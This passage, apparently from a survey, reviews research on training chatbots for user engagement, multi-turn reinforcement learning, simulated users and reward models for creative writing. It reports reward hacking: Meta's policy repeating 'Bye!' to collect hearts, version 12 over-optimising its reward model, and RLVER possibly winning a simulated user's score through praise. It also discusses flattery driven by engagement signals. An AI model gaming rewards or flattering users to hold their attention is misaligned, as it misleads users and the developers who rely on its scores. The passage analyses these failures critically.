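Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three used reward models trained on expert labellers' preferences, with a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. The versions differed in the weight they gave to predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The model wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score, subject to a KL penalty. Meta then tested each version on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

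| Weight on hearts | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Real users supplied the figures for Love reactions, while the helpfulness scores came from the reward model. The 28% increase in Love reactions is small in absolute terms, from 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. Nearly all messages still received none, so the result is weak evidence of how most users felt. The smaller increase is also uncertain, with a margin of error running from under 1% to about 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may send many.

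"Bye" became more common because users often tap a heart as they leave a conversation that has gone well. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive a heart as the average message. Meta's reward model learned this association, and the policy then earned higher scores by saying goodbye. When users typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight told them to take care and said "Bye!" turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Chai's reward, by contrast, had favoured replies that kept a conversation going.

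The replies also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals low scores because people seldom reward a chatbot for refusing them. Filtering the training data barely helped, and safety scores fell in both versions.

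Han and colleagues found that the lower weight gave a better balance, and the repeated farewells did not appear in that version. They also suggest, but did not test, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. A goodbye given before the user's question was answered would then earn nothing.

### CharacterFlywheel

In March 2026 Meta published *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a much longer account of training for engagement, in which user signals play a smaller part. It describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by April 2025.

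Each round started from conversations with the latest version. Meta removed those that failed privacy and safety checks, thinned out near-duplicates and limited any one character to 3% of the sample. Annotators either read these conversations or chatted with the characters, and chose the more engaging of two replies. They also marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies.

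The annotators' choices trained the main reward model, a Bradley–Terry model with 70 billion parameters. Predicting these choices was difficult because people often disagree about what is engaging. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair. When all three agreed, the trained model matched their judgment about 71% of the time, compared with 67% without this training. It matched a randomly chosen annotator only about 60% of the time, barely better than before. Reward models also became outdated quickly. On later batches of comparisons from live chats, older models were right only 50–55% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Adding the new comparisons raised this to between 63% and 67%, which supports retraining the reward model for each round.

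Meta also trained classifiers to predict users' reactions, including hearts, thumbs and whether a user replied within ten minutes. Only two of these, for thumbs-up and continued chatting, proved reliable enough to use. They helped to choose which sampled replies would serve as examples for supervised fine-tuning, but Meta kept them out of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues had found several biases that a policy could exploit:

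- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so the classifier favoured long answers over useful questions.
- They tended to give it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. A thumbs-up signal had contributed to a similar problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier could score well by recognising the type of conversation.
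- The classifiers relied too much on how the user had felt about earlier replies.

Training had three stages. The model first imitated high-scoring replies, mostly to recent users' prompts, along with other examples. A small round of DPO then made urgent fixes to safety and style. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the model to get a higher score from the preference model for its next reply in a conversation.

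Meta measured the results in week-long A/B tests. It tracked engagement breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and engagement depth, which reflects the amount of use among those who used them. For reinforcement learning, Meta first used online DPO, which builds preference pairs from the current model's replies. In a test with the same starting model and data, GRPO raised breadth by 1.5% more than online DPO did. Nie and colleagues think this is because GRPO learns from the scores of all the replies sampled for a prompt.

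The choice of prompts mattered more. Training on prompts from conversations with the latest model, instead of older ones, raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. This is some of the better public evidence for Lambert's advice to keep the data close to the current model, though it concerns prompts, not comparisons.

Meta also changed how it found difficult prompts. Choosing those with the lowest average reward had produced four times too many romantic and other role-play conversations, because the reward model scored long conversations lower in general. Meta therefore switched to prompts whose replies varied most in score. These prompts also suit GRPO, which learns only from differences in score.

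Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased both breadth and depth. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. Some of the gains had other causes. For example, letting characters create pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7%, and letting them send pictures unprompted contributed to a further rise of 2.1%.

The characters also got better at staying in role. The rate at which they broke their creators' instructions, as measured by an LLM judge, fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But the model's general ability declined somewhat. By version 7, it scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68% for the Llama model of the same size.

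### The failure of version 12

Version 12 was the exception. Meta compared each new version with its predecessor by counting how often the reward model scored the new reply higher. On prompts from ordinary users, successful versions usually won 50–65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7%, which looked like unusually good progress, but it won only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. When Meta tried it on real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply.

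Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had moved into a region where the reward model was unreliable, which is a case of over-optimisation in a live product. They began to treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and capped the win rate at 65%, with 60% as the ideal. The next three versions stayed within this limit, and engagement rose again. The failure was one of their reasons for keeping user signals out of reinforcement learning.

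The 65% ceiling is a rule of thumb based on one failure and a few successes. Meta also changed its annotation guidelines and training data after version 12 to reduce the emojis, so the ceiling may not have caused the recovery. There is also no reason to expect the same ceiling to be right for another reward model. The warning from the two sets of prompts probably applies more generally, because a real improvement should persist on prompts from another source.

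### Learning from what users say next

Users' next messages can be much more informative than a heart or a departure, because people often say what was wrong with a reply. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, looked for such comments in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They had a language model classify users' responses to 10,000 replies. About 82% expressed no clear opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive, since people complain about bad answers but usually just move on after good ones.

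To find more signs of approval, the researchers counted a relevant follow-up question as mildly positive. They discarded unclear cases and kept about 186,000 replies, graded from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). Their reward model estimates the probabilities that a reply's grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The reward is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a reward of 2.6. This is the model's estimate of the reply's average grade, so unlike a Bradley–Terry score, it can be interpreted without comparing it to another reply's score.

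Users' angry responses to justified refusals again produced wrong labels. A language model found 572 such cases among the 186,000 examples and corrected their labels. With the corrections, the smaller of two reward models recognised a proper refusal as the better reply 90.4% of the time, compared with only 28.5% without them. But its accuracy at recognising when a harmless request deserved an answer fell from 97% to 72%. A few hundred labels can evidently make a reward model much more cautious or permissive.

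Peng and colleagues used the larger reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by online DPO. This raised its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests scored by an LLM judge, from 55.7 to 63.5, while training with a conventional reward model raised it only to 57.7. DPO on replies sampled before training brought no gain on this test, which also suggests that fresh samples matter. Language models interpreted the users' messages and judged the results, so the study does not show that people would prefer the trained model.

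In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used the content of users' comments, not just whether they were positive. If a user asked for more detail, for example, a language model rewrote the earlier reply to add it. The rewrite and the original formed a preference pair for DPO. They also had a language model summarise each user's tastes from past conversations, so that the policy could learn to suit different people. For requests without a comment, they sampled 64 replies and had an existing reward model score them in light of this summary.

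In the same WildChat collection, Jin and colleagues classified 26.5% of user messages as new attempts with feedback. That is about 36% of the messages after the first in each conversation, twice the share that Peng and colleagues counted as negative. The gap seems to come mostly from definitions, since Jin and colleagues also counted messages that only refined or clarified a request.

An LLM judge compared the models' replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The starting model won 32.5% of the time, the model trained on rewrites 52%, and the one trained with the reward model 51.3%. Ten people, who judged 50 replies each, preferred the two trained models to the starting model 73% and 74% of the time.

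The users' comments account for only part of the gain. Training on new replies that a language model wrote without seeing the comments raised the win rate to 46.3%, so the comments contributed about 6 points to a gain of nearly 20. Jin and colleagues also used a reward model to discard bad rewrites, and without this filtering the gain almost disappeared. A further weakness is that they replaced ChatGPT's side of the conversations with replies from Llama. Llama had the surrounding conversation as context, but the users had been commenting on ChatGPT's replies.

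Both studies found that the same amount of data worked better when it came from more people. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from ten users with many conversations each. This supports the argument for learning from the public, but neither study compared a large group of users with an equally large group of paid labellers.

### Is engagement a good aim?

Irvine and colleagues argue that engagement is the most important quality of a social chatbot, because people use one for entertainment and will talk for longer and return if they enjoy it. Scoring replies by their overlap with a reference answer would penalise creative ones, and human ratings are expensive and subjective. With version 12, the reward model's score on user prompts had improved, but real users' behaviour confirmed that something had gone wrong. Engagement can therefore be a valuable check on a reward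 model, even if it is a poor thing to maximise.

The main objection is that people do not always benefit from what holds their attention. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) mathematically models an algorithm that maximises engagement and a user whose impulses can conflict with their considered preferences. In this model, the user does not deliberately choose what they consume during a session, so their consumption reveals little about what they would want on reflection. This is an assumption, not a finding about chatbot users, but it shows how a company could measure behaviour perfectly and still misread what people value.

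*Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve people's well-being, makes a related criticism of preference labels. A label that compares two replies in a single session favours whatever feels supportive at that moment, often agreement and reassurance, even though a person's longer-term interests may call for discomfort or disagreement. The criticism applies to paid labellers as well as users, but a company that earns money from continued use has an extra reason to ignore it.

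It is harder to establish whether longer use of chat companions helps or harms people. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or play word games for three weeks. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. Random assignment makes this good evidence about cause and effect, but three weeks of assigned chatting may differ from companionship that someone chose and kept up for a year.

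In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied people who had made that choice. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for role-play and companionship, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at first tended to continue. Heavier use at the second survey was associated with less time spent with other people in person, which was in turn associated with lower well-being. Use at the first survey had no significant direct link to well-being at the second.

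The associations were small. A person whose use was one standard deviation above average had about 0.17 standard deviations less contact with others, and the estimated difference in well-being through this lower contact was only about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers measured contact only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots displaced company or people with little company turned to chatbots. Most of the original participants had dropped out by then, and a statistical correction can only partly make up for that.

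Zhang and colleagues conclude that companies should not make engagement their main goal, and suggest building companions that help people spend time with each other. Their data are too weak to show that heavy use causes harm. Chai's and Meta's results do not show a benefit either, because the companies measured how much people used the chatbots, not how their lives went. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found companions can reduce loneliness and help people feel heard, so the effect may well depend on the person and the kind of use.

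None of this well-being research compares a chatbot trained for engagement with a similar one that wasn't. The companies already make that comparison in their A/B tests, which assign people at random, and Chai followed its users for 30 days. Asking the people in these tests about their loneliness, sleep and time with friends would test the value of engagement more directly than measuring again how long they stayed.

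## Can training take the whole conversation into account?

People judge a chatbot partly by how the whole conversation turns out, but most training optimises only the next reply. The developer takes an existing conversation, keeps the earlier turns fixed and has the policy write the next one. The reward model scores that reply, and training moves on to another conversation. Nie and colleagues optimised single replies in this way for Meta's AI characters, although their aim was to keep people coming back.

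This works against any reply whose value appears later. A clarifying question gives the user nothing yet, so raters tend to prefer an answer that looks complete. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that a rater can't easily tell which reply is better without seeing how the user responds and what the chatbot does with the information. The same problem affects replies that are part of a plan, such as a seller's high opening price, which may look like a mistake until the haggling is over.

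Rewarding the whole conversation makes it hard to work out how much each reply contributed to a result several turns later, a problem called credit assignment. If every reply in a successful conversation gets the same credit, training reinforces the clumsy ones along with the good ones.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a user wants a wedding speech but has said little about the couple. The chatbot can write the speech at once or ask a question first. A speech that suits the occasion gets a reward of 1, and the chatbot's first reply, whichever it chooses, also gets an immediate reward for how helpful it looks.

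| First reply | Reward now | Chance of a good speech | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the speech | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Ask a question | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Writing the speech immediately scores higher on the next reply alone, 0.6 to 0.3, but asking a question first has the higher total. The advantage of asking is small and depends on the request. If the user had given enough detail to raise the chance of a good speech from 0.5 to 0.7, writing it immediately would total 1.3, and the question would waste their time.

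Luck also makes the advantage of asking hard to see. In any one conversation, writing at once scores either 1.6 or 0.6, and asking scores either 1.3 or 0.3. If one conversation of each kind is compared, writing at once wins 55% of the time, although asking scores higher on average. A method that only counted wins would therefore favor writing at once, and one that averages the scores needs many samples.

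*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes a method that continues the conversation from the same point both ways, once with a question and once with an answer, and subtracts a penalty for asking. A value model learns to estimate the total reward for each choice. In the wedding example, a value model that predicted 1.15 for both would be off by only 0.05 each time but couldn't be used to choose between them, so the researchers also train it on the difference between the two totals. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) instead rewards each question for how well it draws out the missing fact, and adds a bonus at the end for asking only when necessary.

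### Comparing whole conversations

Shani and colleagues, at Google, developed multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), which learns from comparisons of complete conversations. A preference model takes two conversations and estimates the probability that the first is better. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, which places conversations on a single scale, it can represent preferences that run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In that case there may be no highest-scoring policy, so MTPO searches for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

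The current policy holds two conversations from the same starting point, and the preference model compares them. A value model estimates, at each turn, how likely the conversation is to end up as the preferred one. Replies that improve its prospects become more probable. In the idealised version, each update is

new π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(αη) × π(y)^(1−αη) × exp(η × Q(y))

Here Q(y) is the chance that a conversation continuing with reply y will beat one generated by the current policy, minus a KL penalty. The number η sets the step size, and α sets how strongly the reference model π₀ pulls the policy back. The researchers proved that repeating this update leads to the equilibrium, although their practical version only approximates it.

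They tested MTPO on simulated lessons in which a teacher had to explain a topic to a student who might prefer discussion, lectures or hands-on work. Small language models played both roles. Gemini Ultra, a much larger model, wrote the example lessons, supplied the preferences for training and judged the main comparison.

Ordinary RLHF using a reward for the whole lesson beat RLHF using a reward for single replies 55% of the time with 770-million-parameter models and 82% of the time with 3-billion-parameter models. The best version of MTPO beat whole-lesson RLHF 71% of the time with the smaller models and 86% of the time with the larger ones. In another test, the policy played a car dealer trying to get a high price. A policy trained with MTPO, using only judgments of which of two conversations was better, reached an average reward of 57.1, close to the 58.4 of a policy trained on the prices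 themselves.

Shani and colleagues also tried labelling single replies by playing out the lesson after each one and comparing the endings. Policies trained on these labels still did worse than the multi-turn methods. One likely reason is that the labels reflected how the old policy would continue the lesson, so they went out of date as the policy changed. No people took part, so the experiments show only that MTPO can produce lessons that Gemini judges to be good.

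Considering just one more exchange takes fewer resources. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, simulated the user's response and the model's next answer before collecting preferences. In question answering, models trained on these preferences were better at deciding when to ask a clarifying question than models trained on standard labels.

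### Two futures from the same point

In stored conversations, another model usually wrote the chatbot's earlier turns, so a policy trained on them never practises dealing with the consequences of its own replies. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a method called REFUEL.

The policy first holds a conversation of up to five turns with a simulated user. REFUEL picks one turn at random, goes back to it, has the policy write a different reply and lets the conversation run to the end again. A reward model scores both complete conversations. They are identical up to the chosen turn, so the difference between their scores is, on average, the difference in value between the two replies. The policy then learns by minimising

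loss = ( (1/η) × [log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) − log(π(y′)/πₜ(y′))] − [r(c) − r(c′)] )²

where πₜ is the policy before the update, y and y′ are the two replies, and c and c′ are the conversations that followed. As in DPO, the term that nobody can compute cancels out. Because the loss is a squared error, the policy learns the average difference in score. In the wedding example it would learn the 0.1 advantage of asking, even though asking loses most single comparisons. With η = 5, a policy that asked half the time would move to asking 62% of the time.

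Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama to simulate the user. The reward came from ArmoRM, an existing reward model trained on a mixture of human and machine ratings. GPT-4 compared the trained model's replies with the starting model's at each of five turns. Comparisons with three simpler methods that used the same kind of update show what each part of REFUEL adds.

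| Average win rate against the starting model | Earlier turns from stored conversations | Earlier turns by the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the last reply only | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Training on any turn, played to the end | 54.2% | 56.6% |

Each change seems to add 2 or 3 points, though with 500 test conversations, differences this small are uncertain. The trend across turns is more informative, with a version of DPO that used stored conversations falling from a 57% win rate at the first turn to 49% at the fifth, while REFUEL rose from 55% to 59%. The researchers emphasise that their small model outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama in long conversations. It did so at the fourth and fifth turns, but the larger model was well ahead at the first two and had a higher average, 61.2%.

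### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the idea to helping people write, and tested it on people. Their reward for a reply is the average score of several conversations that might follow it:

score = task result − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The middle term penalises conversations that make the user read and write a lot, with λ setting the penalty per token. An LLM judge scores interactivity, which covers how well the assistant engages with the user and finds out what they need. To limit computation, the researchers simulated three continuations of each reply and looked at most two turns ahead.

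For the writing task, GPT-4o-mini played a user who wanted a particular article from the blogging site Medium. Its instructions were to make vague requests at first, put in little effort and sometimes make mistakes. The task result was the BLEU score, a crude measure of quality based on how many short word sequences the finished document shares with the original article.

The starting model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, got a BLEU score of 32.2. Prompting it to ask questions raised this to 35.0, and the best trained version reached 38.5. Another version, trained by online DPO, doubled the interactivity score from 46 to 92 out of 100, but that gain is less surprising because training had rewarded interactivity. A separate comparison supports the method more directly, since policies rewarded for what happened in later turns did better on all three measures than policies rewarded only for the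 immediate reply.

The researchers then asked 201 crowdworkers to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three assistants, over at least eight turns. Compared with the starting model, CollabLLM raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. About 57% of those using CollabLLM gave their finished document a 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39% of those using the starting model. Ratings of the starting model fell later in the conversation, while CollabLLM's rose. One participant praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of".

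These are some of the best results with real people, but looking ahead may not explain all of them. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the assistant's side of the conversations that CollabLLM first learned from, so some of the gain may have come from imitating it. The participants also rated their own documents, and no independent readers did.

The trained model also asked too many questions. On a question-answering test it had not trained for, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%. But the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%. Some crowdworkers complained that it asked for information they had already given.

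*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) has the assistant itself draft a reply, predict how the user will respond and revise the draft before sending it. In simulated work on maths problems, this raised final accuracy to 79.6%, compared with 74.1% for ordinary GRPO.

### Comforting a simulated user

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward on how a simulated user feels at the end of the conversation, because an emotional conversation produces no document to score. DeepSeek-V3 plays the user, who has a personality, a problem, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply, DeepSeek-V3 reasons about how the user would feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The conversation lasts up to ten turns, and the reward is the final score divided by 100.

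Training with PPO, with a reasoning step before each reply, raised the average final score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations ending with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. GRPO with the same reasoning step reached 72.0. Without the reasoning step, PPO reached 61.7 and GRPO 68.3. Mathematical ability hardly changed.

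Training was less effective with a more demanding simulated user, which was more reserved and accepted fewer of the model's attempts to help. The resulting policy scored 66.4 when tested with the original user. Even when tested with the demanding user, it scored lower than the policy trained with the original user (44.7 against 59.6). Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak model learns little from a user it almost never pleases.

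The researchers call the reward "verifiable" because the simulated user derives each change in emotion by set steps. But the reward still depends on a language model's judgment, and DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing. The trained model used more praise and empathy, and rarely gave advice. This may comfort people, or DeepSeek-V3 may just score it highly. The researchers point out that the model didn't succeed simply by writing longer replies, but it could have found other shortcuts to a high score.

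Work in 2026 has tried to give credit to individual turns. *MICA* (2026) explains that GRPO has trouble with this because the conversations in a group diverge after the first reply, so later replies no longer answer the same message. Comparing replies to the same message would require new branches at every turn, and four replies at each of ten turns would produce over a million conversations. MICA instead combines each reply's immediate effect with what happens in the rest of the conversation. *EIBench* (2026) also rewards each turn, using changes in a simulated user's anger and trust. The simulated user is instructed not to calm down after "a single nice line".

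Other successors address what the score should measure. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) balances emotional and cognitive needs as they change, whereas earlier methods tracked one or the other. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) includes one simulated conversation in which the RLVER model endorsed a user's hostile view of a conflict and the emotion score fell to 10. The new model recognised that the user wanted appreciation for their creative work, and the score rose to 98. The new model's developers chose this example.

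### Are simulated users realistic enough?

The main objection to this approach is that a policy may learn to please a simulated user who is unlike real people. The usual weaknesses of a reward also remain. Baldo and colleagues found that multi-turn training alone did not stop reward hacking in a counselling model.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people do 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight, and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were more cooperative, volunteered complete information early, seldom objected when the chatbot made a mistake, and rated the service more favourably. The best simulated user scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of resemblance to real users, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. More capable language models were not reliably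 more realistic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real and simulated users in coding and writing tasks, and reduced it somewhat by combining simulators with different strengths.

A policy can come to depend on users who volunteer details. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), chatbots trained with GRPO on simulated users of this kind succeeded about 11 percentage points less often when users left details out.

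Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested the objection on people in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to play a user, and the other was the same model after fine-tuning on real users' messages from WildChat. LLM judges scored each conversation, and the scores were used as the reward. Then 283 people worked on blog posts, creative writing or personal statements, choosing between replies from two assistants at each turn.

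Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score in conversations with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But real people preferred its replies to the untrained model's only 50.6% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user 58.1% of the time, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

This makes CollabLLM's success with a role-playing user harder to interpret. The two projects used different models and training methods, so one result doesn't refute the other. But unlike CollabLLM's study with people, Suh and colleagues' work isolated the effect of the simulated user.

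The choice of simulated user mattered most for open-ended work. LLM judges scored the assistants on a test made from real users' requests. In creative writing, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the one trained with the role-player. There was no clear difference in mathematics and coding. Giving the role-player real opening messages or varied personalities helped but didn't close the gap. Using a larger model improved the fine-tuned user but not the role-player.

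However, fine-tuning on real messages is not a general solution. UserLM, also trained on WildChat, scored only 62.0 in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service study, below many ordinary language models. Learning how people chat with an assistant may not prepare a simulator to play a customer in a dispute with an airline.

A cheaper check is to test a policy with simulated users that were not used to train it. The assistant trained with the role-player scored 72.9 with the fine-tuned user, compared with 82.5 for the one trained with that user, so this test would have revealed the problem before anyone recruited participants. It can still miss faults that the simulators share. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains policies with learned simulators and tests them on a panel of nine, but does not test them with people.

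A few smaller projects have tested their assistants with people. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), which trains assistants to remember a user's preferences between sessions, reports that a user study confirmed its simulated results. In *CollabBench* (2026), 15 people completed household tasks in a virtual home in fewer steps with trained assistants than with the original model. They found the assistant efficient but cold when its training left out a reward for the user's feelings.

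Even with a perfectly realistic simulated user, developers would still have to decide what to reward. MIMESIS warns that a higher score does not guarantee that the user benefits, particularly when the policy's task is to persuade. Shani and colleagues' car dealer, for instance, earned a higher reward the more its customer paid.

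## Can a reward model tell good writing from bad?

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's stories only if the reward model gives better stories higher scores. Researchers test this with pairs of texts for which people have chosen the better one, and count how often the reward model scores the chosen text higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The results depend heavily on whose choices researchers use to train and test the reward model.

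### Where preferences about fiction come from

The largest public source of reader preferences between stories is Reddit's r/WritingPrompts forum, where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. The votes are free and come from people reading for pleasure, but they depend on more than quality. A story posted early has longer to collect votes, and a well-known author may attract them regardless of how good the story is.

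In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) tried to filter out some of these effects. They kept stories with at least ten votes, between 50 words and 2,048 tokens long, and paired them only if their votes differed by at least 25%. The story with more votes also had to be the later one, so that extra time to collect votes could not explain its lead. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training, all from before 2023, and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

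Filtering the pairs helped more than adding more of them. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy. Another, trained on about a million pairs without the length balancing, reached 70% and usually gave the longer story the higher score. Both did worse than a model of the same size trained on the filtered pairs.

However, filtering cannot remove the taste of the forum's users. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had a twist or a clever punchline. In a statistical analysis of the pairs, stories with witty or darkly funny dialogue tended to win, while those with long passages of world-building tended to lose. Readers of fantasy novels might well choose differently.

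Unlike Reddit, crowdworkers can provide comparisons of any two texts, including new ones by the model in training, but they agree very little about literary quality. Games are another source of preferences. In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues recorded 44,226 choices by 8,167 players of branching stories written by an AI system. These choices show what players wanted to happen next rather than which passage was better written.

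Professional writers judge more consistently but cost more. *Rewarding Creativity* used just over 4,000 pairs of stories that screenwriters had judged, less than a tenth as many pairs as LitBench. It also added pairs on which several language models agreed, regardless of which story was shown first. This provided more data but made the reward partly reflect the language models' preferences.

Writers can also supply preferences by editing. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,282 paragraphs drafted by language models and edited by professional writers. They treated each edited paragraph as better than its draft and also used scores from 1 to 10 for both. The two versions share a subject and much of their wording, so the comparison is mainly about the prose. But editing a paragraph can't do much about a dull plot, and the pairs include no excellent writing drafted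 by a person. The researchers later added 180 published paragraphs to fill this gap. They gave every paragraph by an award-winning author a 10 and every one by a creative writing student a 7.5, so these scores reflect the writers' standing rather than a judgement of each paragraph.

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, constructed most of their roughly 100,000 training pairs artificially:

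- About 6,000 pairs compare human stories by how many people read them.
- In about 30,000, a language model rewrote a human story to make it worse, for example by changing only the ending.
- In about 10,000, two language models continued the same story, and the preferred version came from the one that had seen the human author's continuation.
- In the rest, a language model chose between two generated stories.

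The researchers checked the assumptions behind the rewritten stories and the continuations on only 20 examples each.

### How well the trained models do

All four projects compared their reward models with general-purpose LLM judges.

| Project | Test | Trained reward model | Best LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories | 78% | 73% |
| *Rewarding Creativity* | 500 pairs judged by screenwriters | 68.3% | 62.0% |
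| Chakrabarty and colleagues | five sets of pairs, four with expert judgements | 74.3% | 64.3% |
| Xia and colleagues | 1,133 choices of the best of four stories | 75.0% | 66.3% |

In each case, a fairly small model trained on writing preferences did better than much larger models without this training. But each team chose its own test, and usually drew at least part of it from the same kind of source as the training data.

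The 74.3% is an average of very uneven results. The reward model trained on edits was right 99.8% of the time on one set of pairs, each with a human text and an AI text, but only 51.0% of the time on votes from the public site Arena. Pangram, which detects AI text and has no training in literary quality, averaged 65.0% on the five sets because experts usually preferred the human text. Without the set on which the reward model scored 99.8%, the reward model averaged 68% and Pangram 56%, so the reward model had learned more than how to recognise AI prose. GPT-4o had the opposite bias, choosing the human text only 7.5% of the time on the excluded set.

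A more demanding test of a reward model is whether people like the new texts it selects. Chakrabarty and colleagues had a language model produce 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random edit and the edit that the reward model scored highest. The highest-scoring edit did best, with an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. Individual writers agreed with the reward model 80% of the time when two scores differed by more than three points, but only 55% of the time, close to chance, when they differed by half a point or less.

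For each of about 100 prompts, Xia and colleagues had people rank 16 stories written by a Llama model. The story that the researchers' reward model picked ranked below another reward model's pick in less than 30% of head-to-head comparisons.

The LitBench result was much weaker. Fein and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to generate 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked crowdworkers to compare the stories their reward model scored highest and lowest. The crowdworkers chose the highest-scoring story only 56.4% of the time. The researchers present this as support for their model, but the top and bottom of 64 stories should have been easy to tell apart. Perhaps the generated stories differed little in quality, or the crowdworkers' tastes differed from those of Reddit users. During training, a reward model scores only stories written by the policy, so this test is closer to actual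 use than the one on which the model reached 78%.

### When both texts are correct

General-purpose reward models do very well on ordinary tests. Skywork-Reward, a popular open model, scored 93% on the standard benchmark, RewardBench, but only 60.5% on the writing tests in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*. Many of RewardBench's pairs contrast a good answer with one that has a factual error, ignores the instructions or is unsafe.

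In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) built WritingPreferenceBench, a test without such clues. They had 20 language models write pieces in 51 categories, including poems, science fiction, speeches and product reviews, and removed the roughly 15% that had serious errors or ignored the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creativity and style. The researchers kept pairs in which at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point, but dropped pairs that differed greatly in length. The final set has 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

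Standard reward models, which output only a number, averaged 52.7% across the two languages, and LLM judges averaged 53.9%. The third group was three generative reward models from the RM-R1 series, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models (average of four) | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| LLM judges (average of 14) | 55.5% | 52.0% |
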